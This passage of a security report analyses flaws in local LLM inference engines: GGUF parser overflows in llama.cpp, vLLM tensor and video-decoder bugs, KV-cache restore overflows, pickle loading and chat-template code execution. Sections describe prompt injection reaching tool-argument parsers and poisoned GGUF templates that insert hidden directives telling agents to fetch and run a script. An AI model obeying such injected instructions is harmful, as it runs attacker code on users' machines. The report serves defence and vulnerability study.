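dimensions × bytes per number     size of one tensor       CVE-2026-33298
running total over all tensors    size of the tensor data  CVE-2025-53630
tensor data + tensor records      size of the allocation   CVE-2026-27940
```

Each line uses the result of the line above. A check on the running total can detect wrapping only in that addition. If the size of one tensor has already wrapped from 272 to 16, adding it to a total of 100 gives 116, which passes the check. The check also can't detect wrapping on the next line, where a valid total can wrap when the loader adds the records.

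Bug reports tend to encourage narrow repairs. A reporter sends a file that triggers an overflow, a developer adds a check, and the file no longer triggers it. That is good evidence that the calculation is fixed, but another file can reach the same allocation through a different calculation. The 2024 reports had already shown that the pattern recurs, with five unsafe sums in one parser. Finding the rest requires tracing every number from the file to every place where the program uses it as a size, including general library functions like `ggml_nbytes`.

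A broader defence is to compare what the file declares with what it contains. *Bleeding Llama*, a blog post mainly about a flaw in Ollama's own GGUF loader, quotes llama.cpp code that does this. The parser starts with the file's real length and tracks how many bytes remain. If a string's declared length exceeds that number, the parser can reject the string before allocating any memory. The same check covers many fields, regardless of any later arithmetic.

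Comparing a tensor's size with the length of the file doesn't reliably catch integer overflow. The parser calculates the size by multiplying the tensor's dimensions, and if the product wraps, the wrong number can be small enough to pass. The multiplication therefore needs its own check. Developers can put such checks into a few shared functions for multiplying and adding sizes and use those functions everywhere, which is easier to review than a separate test for each calculation.

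### Reports from May to September 2026

On 15 May 2026, 135266653 (2026) posted six more findings in GGUF readers to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. The attached *Security Advisory* gives no CVE numbers and names no build that fixes them. It credits the discoveries to an automated audit by Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research. It gives the same date for discovery and publication, and its timeline lists no private report to the maintainers before publication.

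The advisory rates one finding as critical. llama.cpp checks that a file's alignment is a power of two but sets no upper limit on it. On a 32-bit system, a very large alignment can make a sum wrap around when the reader rounds a position up, which sends the reader to the wrong place in the file. The advisory warns that this could lead to out-of-bounds reads and disclosure. But by its own description, the sample file only makes the reader jump past the end of the file, which isn't a memory error. A read there returns no data, and harm would follow only if the program continued as though it had received some.

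The advisory also applies this finding to 64-bit systems, apparently by mistake. It calculates the rounding with 32-bit numbers, but the code it quotes stores the alignment in a variable that is 64 bits wide on those systems.

Two findings concern memory exhaustion. The first is that llama.cpp allows strings of up to 1 GiB and arrays of up to about a billion elements. The advisory describes these limits as excessive but notes that checks on the remaining bytes provide some protection. The second finding, which is more convincing, is that the project's Python reader doesn't limit the number of tensor dimensions, and a crafted file can make it try to read about 32 GiB. The C++ reader rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, so the flaw would affect people who inspect or convert models with the Python tools, not an agent that loads them through llama.cpp's C++ code.

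The other three findings are a risky conversion between integer types, an element type that the file reader doesn't check immediately, and a possible division by zero. In each case, the advisory either describes the problem as theoretical or mentions an existing check that limits it. None of the six findings includes a demonstration of memory corruption. They may still be worth fixing, but they matter much less than the two overflows from March.

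A newer OSV entry, *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), published on 1 September, reports a "reachable assertion" in the GGUF reader of build b5693 and earlier, all of which predate even the July 2025 repair. An assertion stops the program if a condition that should always be true is false, and a reachable one can be triggered by outside input. The entry's score is also odd, since it records a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability, whereas a failed assertion normally causes a crash.

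### Who is responsible for an untrusted model

llama.cpp's maintainers have long told users to be careful with model files. llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, in the copy that Debian packaged with build 8064, says to run untrusted models in a sandbox such as a container or a virtual machine. Untrusted models include any from unknown developers. The policy also recommends comparing the hash of a downloaded file with a known good value. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint.

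On 11 January 2026, the maintainers narrowed llama.cpp's *Security Policy* by merging a change titled "security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability" (ngxson, 2026). An earlier edition, from build 7593, did not list the code it covered, and it accepted reports prepared with AI if people disclosed this and reviewed the report by hand. The later edition lists the parts of the project it covers, requires a working proof of concept and rejects reports written entirely by AI. For the bundled server, it excludes the web interface, experimental features and denial-of-service bugs.

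The policy is ambiguous about parser flaws. It covers code in the `ggml` directory, which contains the GGUF parser. But both editions also state that no topic in the section on using llama.cpp securely counts as a vulnerability, and the first topic in that section is untrusted models. Read literally, the policy covers memory errors in the parser but excludes untrusted models, the usual way of triggering them.

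The maintainers seem to interpret the policy more narrowly. After the January change, the project published advisories for CVE-2026-27940 and CVE-2026-33298, both of which require a crafted model file. The maintainers appear to treat memory corruption in the parser as their bug to fix and leave users to contain anything else an untrusted model might do, although the policy doesn't state that distinction.

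The maintainers have a good case. They describe themselves as volunteers working on a "reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to prepare a fix. A volunteer team can't promise that a large C++ program will handle every hostile file correctly, and a sandbox also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. The requirement for a working demonstration makes sense given the May audit, which was labelled "critical" but included no evidence of memory corruption.

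To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to get someone to load the crafted file. The scores for both 2026 overflows reflect this. GCVE lists CVE-2026-33298 at 7.8 with user action required, and Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service, gives CVE-2026-27940 the same assessment. CVE-2025-53630 was scored as requiring no user action, although it was also in the GGUF loader. The newer scores seem to better match how people use an agent such as Goose, where someone has to choose the model.

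Hashes remove much of the remaining risk for an organisation that uses a few approved models. If its security team has examined a file and recorded the hash, an attacker can't replace the file without causing a mismatch. The agent can refuse to load any file whose hash isn't on record.

The counterargument to "the user has to load the file" is that every user does this, since local inference normally starts with choosing a model from Hugging Face. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) notes that compressed versions of new open models appear within days of each release. People other than the original developers often make these versions, and a hash cannot help a user who has no trusted value to compare it with. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, not that the original was safe. Archibald warned in 2024 that attackers could use model files to distribute malware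 to developers.

Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, also regard GGUF metadata as a trust boundary, a point where a program must check outside data before using it. They found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, some of which an attacker reaches through prompts or saved state rather than the model file. They complain that the maintainers closed several advisories without a fix, including one on 5 January 2026 for an integer overflow they had reported the previous July. The researchers eventually obtained CVE numbers from VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign them. When they checked build b9445 on 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still present, and they published their own patches.

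This is one side's account, and the closed reports in its timeline concern a batch function, the Android binding and the server. It shows disagreement about what the project should fix, but not that the maintainers refuse to repair the GGUF parser. They have handled parser flaws better, with a fix within a week in 2024 and fixed builds for both of the 2026 overflows.

The sandbox advice is harder to apply to an in-process agent than either side acknowledges. The policy recommends that users isolate the model, but a Goose user can only isolate Goose as a whole. A container around Goose could protect the rest of the computer from a crafted file, but it would also restrict an agent whose purpose is to edit files and run commands. Inside the container, llama.cpp would still share memory with the conversation and the approval settings. The policy also recommends a sandbox to protect private data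 from leaks, which requires keeping that data outside the sandbox. Only the agent's developers can arrange this, by moving the engine into a separate process, as OpenClaw's developers did.

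## Crafted prompts, media and saved state: memory errors during inference

An agent can block crafted files that exploit the GGUF parser flaws by accepting only model files with approved hashes. But the engine still has to process prompts, images and saved conversations, and outsiders can often choose part of that data. Researchers have found memory errors in llama.cpp and vLLM that an attacker could trigger through such data, even when the model file is legitimate.

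### Where outside data meets native code

A model call can involve up to seven steps, though a plain text request skips three of them:

| Step | Data that someone else may choose | Documented flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Web pages, emails and tool results in the prompt | CVE-2025-52566, llama.cpp |
| Media decoding | Images and video | CVE-2026-22778, vLLM |
| Loading prompt embeddings | Tensors sent in place of text | CVE-2025-62164, vLLM |
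| Restoring cached state | Files saved from earlier conversations | CVE-2026-43629, llama.cpp |
| Forward pass | Values that enter the arithmetic | None in the advisories discussed here |
| Detokenization | Token strings from the model file | CVE-2025-49847, llama.cpp |
| Reply parsing | Text that the model writes | CVE-2025-9141, vLLM (not a memory error) |

The forward pass is the arithmetic that turns tokens into a score for every possible next token. Detokenization converts the chosen tokens back into text.

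Agents are more exposed than ordinary chat programs at the first two steps. In a chat program, the user types most of the prompt, but an agent's scaffold fills the prompt with whatever its tools return. The author of a web page can therefore send text to the tokenizer without an account on the machine.

### CVE-2025-52566: a size comparison in the tokenizer

llama.cpp's tokenizer copies token numbers into a buffer that the calling program provides. Before copying, it compares the number of tokens with the room in the buffer. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), this comparison mixed signed and unsigned integers, so carefully chosen text could overflow the heap buffer. The entry lists all earlier builds as affected, and build b5721 fixed the flaw.

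A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, so the bits that represent 200 as an unsigned integer represent −56 as a signed one. Suppose a tokenizer has produced 200 tokens and the buffer has room for 100. If the size check reads the count as signed, it compares −56 with 100 and passes. If the copying code then reads the count as unsigned, it writes 200 tokens into space for 100.

The model file can be harmless, but the attacker needs to control enough of the prompt, which may mean a very large amount of text. In CVE-2025-49847, a similar llama.cpp flaw, the code converted a length to a signed 32-bit integer, which turns negative only above 2,147,483,647. If the tokenizer's count had the same width, the text would probably have to be gigabytes long. No ordinary web page is that long, and a scaffold could remove the danger by limiting the length of a prompt before passing it on.

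MITRE's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) includes an assessment, made on the day of publication, that lists a proof of concept. The record describes a heap overflow but doesn't state whether the proof of concept did more than crash the program.

The flaw's severity score, 8.6 out of 10, assumes a local attack that requires a person to take some action. For an agent, that action may just be the original request to look something up. In an agent built like Goose, the overflow could reach the conversation or approval settings.

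### CVE-2026-22778: an address leak and a video decoder

Some models accept images or video, which the engine must decode into arrays of numbers before the forward pass. vLLM is largely written in Python, but it uses native libraries for this decoding. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) describes two flaws that an attacker could combine to run commands on a vLLM server.

One flaw in vLLM disclosed a heap address when a client sent an invalid image, because the Python library PIL included the address in its error text and vLLM returned that text to the client. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leak cut the number of guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from four billion to about eight. That is a drop from roughly 2^32 to 2^3, so the leak revealed about 29 of the 32 unknown bits.

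The other flaw was a heap overflow in the decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format, in the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. An attacker could reach it by sending vLLM the address of a malicious video. The flaws affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 fixed them. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, one route worked before any login, but only servers running a video model were vulnerable.

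In the advisory, the reporters claim full control of execution and refer to an example target on the heap. This is more than a crash log, but it is still their own account. An assessment from 3 February 2026 in MITRE's record lists exploitation as "none".

The affected process was the vLLM server, and the attacker was a client who could send requests and read the errors. If an outsider instead puts a video on a website for an agent to find, the error message goes to the scaffold, and the outsider doesn't learn the address unless the agent repeats the error somewhere public. Without the address, most attempts would probably just crash the process.

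The advisory doesn't discuss programs that load vLLM as a library. If such a program gave vLLM a video to decode, the decoder would probably run in the program's own process, even if vLLM ran the model in a separate one. An agent that decodes video itself with an affected copy of these libraries is exposed to the same overflow, even when its model runs on someone else's computer.

### CVE-2025-62164: positions inside a tensor

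vLLM can also accept prompt embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a model normally derives from tokens. A client that sends them skips tokenization. In versions 0.10.2 up to 0.11.1, where the fix arrived, vLLM loaded these tensors without enough checking, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025).

The problem concerned sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. A list of 1,000 numbers with two non-zero entries might be stored as "0.4 at position 17, 1.2 at position 803". To expand the list, a program allocates a buffer for all 1,000 numbers, fills it with zeros and writes each value at its position. If a position is negative or too large, the program writes outside the buffer.

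PyTorch, the numerical library that vLLM uses, can check for such positions, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default. vLLM didn't add its own check, so a crafted tensor could cause an out-of-bounds write. OSV describes the result as a crash and "potentially" code execution.

The first repair was incomplete here too. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, it only disabled the feature by default, and multimodal embeddings (those for images and other media) were still processed without the validation until version 0.13.0. NVD warns of possible "write-what-where" corruption, in which an attacker chooses both the address and the value. A deliberate attack on an approval flag would need this kind of control. A later flaw let an invalid tensor sent through the chat interface bypass the guard, and the tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists version 0.26.0 as the fix.

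An attacker must be able to submit a tensor. OSV scores the flaw as requiring an account with some privileges, whereas Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the path as unauthenticated. Both may be reasonable, because the need for an account depends on whether the server's operator requires a key.

The original flaw was in the server's Completions endpoint. According to the NixOS record, the tensor in the later flaw goes to Python's default executor, which is normally a pool of threads inside the process that handles HTTP requests. An agent that reaches vLLM over HTTP doesn't share that process.

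SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-62164* quotes part of the patch, which adds a switch for accepting media embeddings to some of vLLM's offline examples, scripts that load vLLM directly with no server. If an agent loaded vLLM the same way, turned on the switch and passed along an untrusted tensor, the bad write could happen in the agent's own process. The advisories don't address this case, and an agent that sends only text would never reach the code.

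### CVE-2026-43629: restoring a saved conversation

The engine stores its results for earlier tokens in the key-value (KV) cache. llama.cpp can save this cache to a file and restore it later to avoid processing a long conversation again. Because the program normally writes the file itself, developers can easily forget that someone may have replaced it.

VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore* describes a heap overflow in the function that restores saved state from a file. The function multiplied the number of cells in the file, each of which holds the results for one token, by a per-cell size without checking for integer overflow. Even when the multiplication didn't overflow, the result could be too large for the buffer. If a cache has room for 100 cells of 2 bytes each and a file declares 120, the function correctly calculates 240 bytes but writes 40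 of them outside the buffer. Safe code therefore has to check the multiplication for overflow and then compare the result with the space available.

The attacker must be able to write to the directory where the server stores saved conversations, and the server must then restore the file. The advisory lists three potential results: damage to the memory manager's records, changes to the model's weights, and code execution through an overwritten function pointer. It describes no demonstration of any of them. An organisation that relies on file hashes would miss changed weights, because the file on disk would still match even though the model in memory had changed.

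NVD's *CVE-2026-43629 Detail* (2026) repeats VulnCheck's score of 9.2 without adding its own assessment. That score is for a network attack that needs no privileges, which is hard to reconcile with the need for write access to a directory. Many outsiders won't have that access, but an agent with file-editing tools may. An attacker could then use a malicious web page to try to make the agent write the file. The directory should be outside the folders that the agent's tools can change.

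Tokarev and Itach, who found the flaw, list it among the five still unpatched in build b9445. VulnCheck's range of affected builds ends earlier, at b9058, which may be the last build someone examined rather than the last vulnerable one. An operator who upgraded to the next build could still have the flaw.

The advisory refers to the server, but Tokarev and Itach also warn developers whose programs call llama.cpp's restore functions as a library. For an in-process agent, the write would land in the agent's heap. On 12 August, Red Hat opened a bug, *CVE-2026-43629 python-llama-cpp-python* (2026), for Fedora's package of the Python binding and listed no fixed version. The bug's title includes "Arbitrary code execution" but omits the advisory's "potentially". Red Hat left the package's maintainers to determine whether the flaw affects their package.

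Tokarev and Itach found a related out-of-bounds read in the code that restores another kind of state used by recurrent models. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) explains that an oversized sequence number in a saved file could make the server write heap data, including pointers, to its logs. Build b8487 fixed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* rates the direct loss of confidentiality as low, but the leaked pointers could help an attacker defeat address randomisation. The attacker would also need to read the logs, though an agent that reads them to diagnose problems could reveal the pointers in a reply.

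The calling program supplies some of the sizes used to allocate memory. Tokarev and Itach list CVE-2026-43627, an unchecked multiplication in the function that allocates space for a batch of tokens, and advise callers to validate the numbers they pass. A scaffold that uses fixed values is at little risk, but one that copies a number from an outside request could let an outsider control the calculation.

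### Weights and the numbers around them

A model's creator chooses the weights, but these numbers normally affect only the results of the arithmetic in the forward pass. A typical operation multiplies a table of weights w by a list of inputs x:

```
y[i] = w[i,1]·x[1] + w[i,2]·x[2] + ... + w[i,n]·x[n]     for i = 1 to m
```

The program calculates the address of w[i,j] from i, j, the row length n and the size of each number. Changing a weight, even from 0.3 to a billion, therefore changes the outputs, perhaps to infinity, but not the addresses the program reads and writes. If m or n is wrong, however, the loop can run past the end of an array.

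Malicious weights can therefore make a model write harmful text or request the wrong tool. The returned-text assumption already allows for that, because it covers every possible reply. The same file also contains metadata and tensor descriptions, whose dimensions, number types, counts and token strings determine how much memory the engine allocates and how far it reads or copies. An audit of the model's behaviour alone would miss a malicious token string, and a check of the file's structure would not show what the weights make the model do.

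A calculated result can affect which memory a program reads when the program uses that result as a position. The weights influence which token the engine picks, and the engine uses that token's number to look up its text. The lookup stays within bounds as long as the vocabulary has at least as many strings as the forward pass produces scores. Some models also use calculated scores to choose which blocks of weights to apply next. If the selection routine mishandled an invalid result, such as zero divided by zero, it could in principle return a position that doesn't exist.

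None of the advisories discussed here documents a memory error caused by weight values alone. The closest case is vLLM's sparse-tensor flaw, in which numbers inside a tensor determined where the program wrote in memory. That tensor came from a request, not a model, but an engine that loaded weights in a sparse format would need to check the same kind of numbers. Whether weight values can only change results or can also cause memory errors depends on how the engine stores and uses them.

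### When the model's output is the input

Detokenization turns tokens back into text using the token strings in the model file. According to OSV's entry for CVE-2025-49847, the function that does this had a faulty length check. The check used the length after conversion, which was negative, while the copy used the original length, so a malicious model could overwrite memory beyond the buffer. The overlong string has to be in the model's vocabulary, so a trusted model file prevents this attack, but not the attack on the tokenizer.

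vLLM's server can also parse the model's reply, converting a tool request from text into structured data for the scaffold. In August 2025 its developers fixed CVE-2025-9141, a flaw in the parser for the coding model Qwen3-Coder. For an argument of unknown type, the parser called Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the operator had to have enabled tool calling and selected this parser, and the argument's type had to be undefined or unrecognised.

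This flaw came from the parser running text as code, not from a memory error, and rewriting the parser in a memory-safe language would not have helped if it still did that. The advisory classes the flaw as unsafe deserialization and, in OSV's copy, describes the attacker as an authenticated user who can get the model to put code in a tool argument. The author of a web page that an agent reads might be able to do the same through prompt injection, without an account on the server.

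The flaw is especially relevant to agents because the parser evaluated the argument before the scaffold received the request, so even a scaffold that carefully checked every tool call would have checked this one too late. The code ran in the vLLM server, and the parser's file is part of the server's OpenAI-compatible interface, so an agent that used vLLM as a library and parsed replies itself would probably not have run the parser. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the parser had been added to vLLM only the month before, and the patch came out on the day of disclosure.

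*Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway et al., 2026) argues more generally that a model's own output can be the first step in compromising the engine that runs it.

### What fuzzing found in vLLM and SGLang

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied fuzzing to vLLM and SGLang, another engine for serving many users. Their tool, GRIEF, generates timed sequences of valid requests. It varies when requests start, overlap and stop, because some bugs appear only when several requests share the engine.

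Zhao and colleagues ran campaigns of eight hours on each engine and report 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed ten, and two received CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type accounts for only 13 of the 15:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |

A language model can give slightly different answers for harmless reasons, so GRIEF replays each suspicious sequence. It finds the first token at which the two outputs differ and compares their log-probabilities in the replay:

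```
Δ = log p(replayed token) − log p(original token)
```

If the two tokens had probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, Δ would be about 0.02, and rounding could explain the difference. With 0.90 and 0.001, Δ would be about 6.8, which would suggest that something else changed the original output. GRIEF dismisses a difference only if Δ is below a set limit and the original token is among the most likely candidates.

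One confirmed bug, CVE-2026-7141, let a request disturb cached state that another request was using. Researchers tested it with maths problems that had known answers, running each problem alone, alongside a normal request and alongside the triggering request. Only the triggering request corrupted the answers. The server didn't crash, and the wrong answers were usually fluent.

Changing the text of the triggering request did not change the corrupted output, so the attacker could cause an error but couldn't control what the error was this way. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, which describes one wrong value as copied from a different request.

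In another test, a single client nearly stalled a vLLM server by repeatedly sending one kind of valid request, one at a time. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token. The median wait for those 16 was 18.8 seconds, compared with 12.1 milliseconds normally. In SGLang, about two minutes of fuzzing produced a sequence of 53 events that crashed the server through a failed assertion.

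All these failures require overlapping requests. An agent with one conversation may never trigger them, but one that serves several people or runs helpers in parallel could. If cache state were corrupted, the returned-text assumption would still hold, since the scaffold still receives only a string. But the corruption would break the companion premise that a reply depends only on its own prompt, which FIDES relies on.

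The paper reports no out-of-bounds writes, but GRIEF isn't designed to detect them. It monitors response times, outputs, resource use and cache events, so it would miss a stray write that changed none of these. AddressSanitizer, which Talos used on llama.cpp's parser, is better suited to detecting such writes.

Testing that looks only for crashes would also miss many ordinary bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) studied bugs in five engines and found that over 35% had symptoms other than crashes. A preliminary test of llama.cpp based on these findings led the core developers to confirm and fix two bugs.

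## Model files that carry code: pickle files and chat templates

The Qwen3-Coder parser in vLLM ran code without any memory error because it passed part of the model's reply to Python's `eval()`. A model file can cause the same kind of failure before the model generates any output. Many PyTorch models come as pickle files, which are lists of instructions that the loader carries out, and a GGUF file's chat template is a small program that runs whenever the engine formats a conversation. Even a loader with no memory-safety flaws will run an attacker's code if the format allows code and nothing restricts it.

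### How a pickle file rebuilds objects

*Deserialization* means rebuilding program objects from stored bytes, and it is unsafe when the bytes can make the program run code. Pickle is Python's built-in format for this, and PyTorch has long used it in checkpoints, its saved model files.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter. Numbers and strings have instructions of their own. For more complicated objects, the file names a function, supplies the arguments and tells the interpreter to call it. In plain words, part of a harmless checkpoint might read:

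```
find the function OrderedDict in the module collections
prepare an empty list of arguments
call the function
take the name "layer1.weight" and the first tensor
store the tensor in the dictionary under that name
```

A pickle file can run code when it is loaded. Programmers define their own types, so pickle needs a general way to build objects it has never seen, and it does this by calling functions that the file names. The file can name any function that Python can import, including one that starts another program. The loader calls that function while it is still reading the file, so a scaffold that inspects the finished object is too late to stop the call.

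An attacker who uses pickle this way gains control of execution, the most serious of the four degrees of breach, without corrupting memory first. Address randomisation doesn't help, because Python finds functions by name. In the approval example, code in a pickle file could look up `approved` by name and set it to true.

Goose reads GGUF files through llama.cpp, so it does not need pickle for its local models. The pickle risk applies to agents that load PyTorch checkpoints into their own Python process.

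### Formats that hold only data

The safetensors format, developed at Hugging Face, contains no instructions. A file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the numbers follow. The format has no way to name a function, so a file can't make the loader call one.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, and reported in 2023 that it had found no flaw that led to code execution. It did find that missing checks allowed a single file to be valid both as safetensors and as another format, and the developers added the checks. The loader now refuses a file whose declared tensors do not fill it exactly, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. GGUF loaders, by contrast, ignore any data after the last tensor.

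Storing weights as plain data keeps them from carrying code, but the program that parses the file can still have memory-safety flaws. GGUF also stores weights this way, and llama.cpp's parser still overflowed its buffers while reading the sizes in the file. A data-only format also doesn't protect someone who runs another file from the same download. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model whose instructions told users to run a script included with it, which downloaded malware that stole browser and wallet data. Researchers found six more repositories with a similar script, and five had "GGUF" in their names.

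### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch can't easily drop pickle because so many existing models use it. Instead, its loading function, `torch.load`, has a restricted mode that the caller selects with `weights_only=True`. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*, this mode was meant to limit loading to basic types such as dictionaries, tensors and lists. The restricted loader checks each function named in the file against a list of approved ones. It would accept the ordered dictionary in the example above and reject a function that starts a program.

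PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe, so developers had good reason to rely on it for files from strangers. In April 2025, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-32434, disclosed Ji'an Zhou's finding that a file could run code even with the restriction on. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Zhou claims to have proved code execution, but the advisory gives no root cause, so it is unclear whether the approved list allowed too much or the file could bypass the list through another part of the loader.

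Zhou found a second flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747, and this one is a memory error. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes two missing checks. The loader accepted the instruction for storing an item in a dictionary even when the target was not a dictionary. It also did not check the number of elements declared for a tensor against the amount of data in the file. If a file declares 1,000 numbers but supplies only 10, code that relies on the declared count can run past the end of the data. llama.cpp's developers had to fix similar mistakes in the GGUF parser.

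The advisory reports memory corruption and lists code execution only as a potential result. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. A file could trigger it without calling a forbidden function, by giving a permitted instruction the wrong kind of object or a false size, so a list of approved functions could not have prevented it. A restricted loader therefore has to validate every instruction it accepts, which takes much more work than blocking dangerous names.

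Vulnerability databases differ on how far exploitation of this second flaw has progressed. Positive Technologies' *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747* calls it "fully weaponized", but nothing in the advisory supports that. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes a CISA assessment, dated 30 January 2026, that lists no known exploitation. The more cautious reading seems right until somebody publishes a working attack.

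The 2025 fix, released in PyTorch 2.6.0, doesn't cover the 2026 flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the distribution's 2.6.0 package as vulnerable. An agent's developers would need 2.10.0 or a package with both fixes backported. If a model consists only of weights, converting its checkpoint to safetensors in an isolated environment removes the need for this interpreter.

### CVE-2024-34359: a template with access to Python

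GGUF files contain no pickle instructions, but they can contain a chat template. Chat models take a conversation in a particular layout, with markers that show who wrote each message, and the layout differs between models. The template describes this layout in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops. A typical template loops through the messages, writes a role marker and the text for each one, and ends with the marker that opens the model's turn.

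The Python binding llama-cpp-python used Jinja2, the Python implementation of this language, to turn the template and the messages into a prompt. Jinja2 lets a template read an object's attributes. In Python, those attributes can lead from an ordinary value to the rest of the interpreter, including functions that run commands. Jinja2 includes a restricted environment that blocks such routes for untrusted templates. OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2024) explains that the binding used the ordinary environment instead.

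The code quoted in the advisory shows when the flaw mattered:

1. The binding loaded the model and read the metadata, including the template.
2. If the calling program had chosen a chat format or supplied its own handler, the binding ignored the template in the file.
3. Otherwise the binding compared the template with formats it recognised, and used its own version if one matched.
4. If none matched, it prepared the file's template with no restrictions.
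5. At each chat request, it rendered that template inside the calling Python process.

Programs that set their own chat format therefore happened to avoid this flaw, but those that relied on the defaults were exposed because an attacker's modified template would not normally match a known format.

The person who reported the flaw demonstrated code execution by changing the template in a small Qwen model, loading the file and asking the model an ordinary question. The template then created an empty file on the computer. This was deliberately harmless, but the template could have run any command that the Python program's user could run. The demonstration is stronger evidence than most of the llama.cpp parser advisories offer.

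The flaw affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, and version 0.2.72 fixed it in May 2024. In April 2026, GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), still listed no available solution, which could mislead a team that checked only there. JFrog, a software-security company, describes the flaw as the only publicly known case in which a GGUF template led to malicious Python code running, and says Ollama was not vulnerable. JFrog says the attack happens when the model loads, but the code in the advisory suggests it happens slightly later, at the first chat request, when an agent would already have put a conversation in memory.

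### Why a memory-safe language would not have helped

The flaw in llama-cpp-python was in the Python code around the engine, and Python is a memory-safe language. The template never read past a buffer or used a freed object. Jinja2 evaluated the template's expressions and Python called the functions they led to, as the rules of both languages allow. Rewriting llama.cpp in Rust would therefore not have fixed the flaw. An engine written entirely in Rust could repeat it by passing templates to an interpreter that can start programs.

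The theorem of Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues covers only state that a component cannot reach, and the template could reach almost everything in the Python process. The rule for a model call therefore fails, as it does after a stray write, because the call renders the template, a program that can change `approved` as well as `reply`.

Limiting what a template can reach helps protect the agent. Jinja2's restricted environment does this with checks inside the process, much as PyTorch's restricted mode does for pickle, but it works only if the checks cover every route a template could use. Düzgün notes that C++ runtimes use a restricted template engine without Python, so attacks that reach the operating system through Python don't work there. This is a better starting point because the engine has no Python functions to hide, but it means that more C++ code processes untrusted text, and that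 code can have its own memory errors.

### The November 2026 templates

A template can also do harm without escaping from its engine, because it controls the text the model receives. Pillar Security (2025) described this attack in July 2025 as "Poisoned GGUF Templates". The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adds a condition to the template. When the condition is met, the template inserts instructions into the prompt, and the user never sees them in the chat window. Pillar also warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a malicious one.

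In November 2026, Düzgün reported finding such templates in real attacks. His project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Five repositories, belonging to two accounts, turned out to be malicious:

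| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | What the template told the model | What had to happen before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Begin every reply with a certain command | A person copies the command and runs it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Download a script and run it | The model obeys, and the agent may run commands |

The Mir2k files also carried a Windows trojan after the last tensor, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. The printed command would extract the trojan and start it. Neither llama.cpp nor the template could do so alone, and Cornelißen (2026) stresses in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that loading the file was not enough to infect a computer. The account uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced them on the 26th. Anyone who downloaded a file before then received the trojan without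 the instruction that led to it.

When the user's last message contained a common phrase, the timdedid templates inserted a false system directive addressed to any agent with a tool for running Windows commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script that the agent was supposed to fetch, so nobody has published what it did. No one has reported an agent that followed the directive either. The models with these templates had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small may well fail to produce a correct tool request even when following the directive.

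### How much of this others have confirmed

The "more than 2,400 victims" in Düzgün's title are Hugging Face downloads, not people, as he explains in the text. Faisal reports that the counter had reached 2,807 by 28 November. One person may download a file several times, and many of the Mir2k downloads may predate the malicious template. The number of infected machines is unknown and could be very small.

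Download counts can also be manipulated. The fake Privacy Filter repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and The Hacker News reports suspicions that someone had inflated both figures to make the repository look trustworthy. There is no comparable evidence for the five GGUF repositories, but the case is a reason not to treat the 2,428 downloads as a measure of harm.

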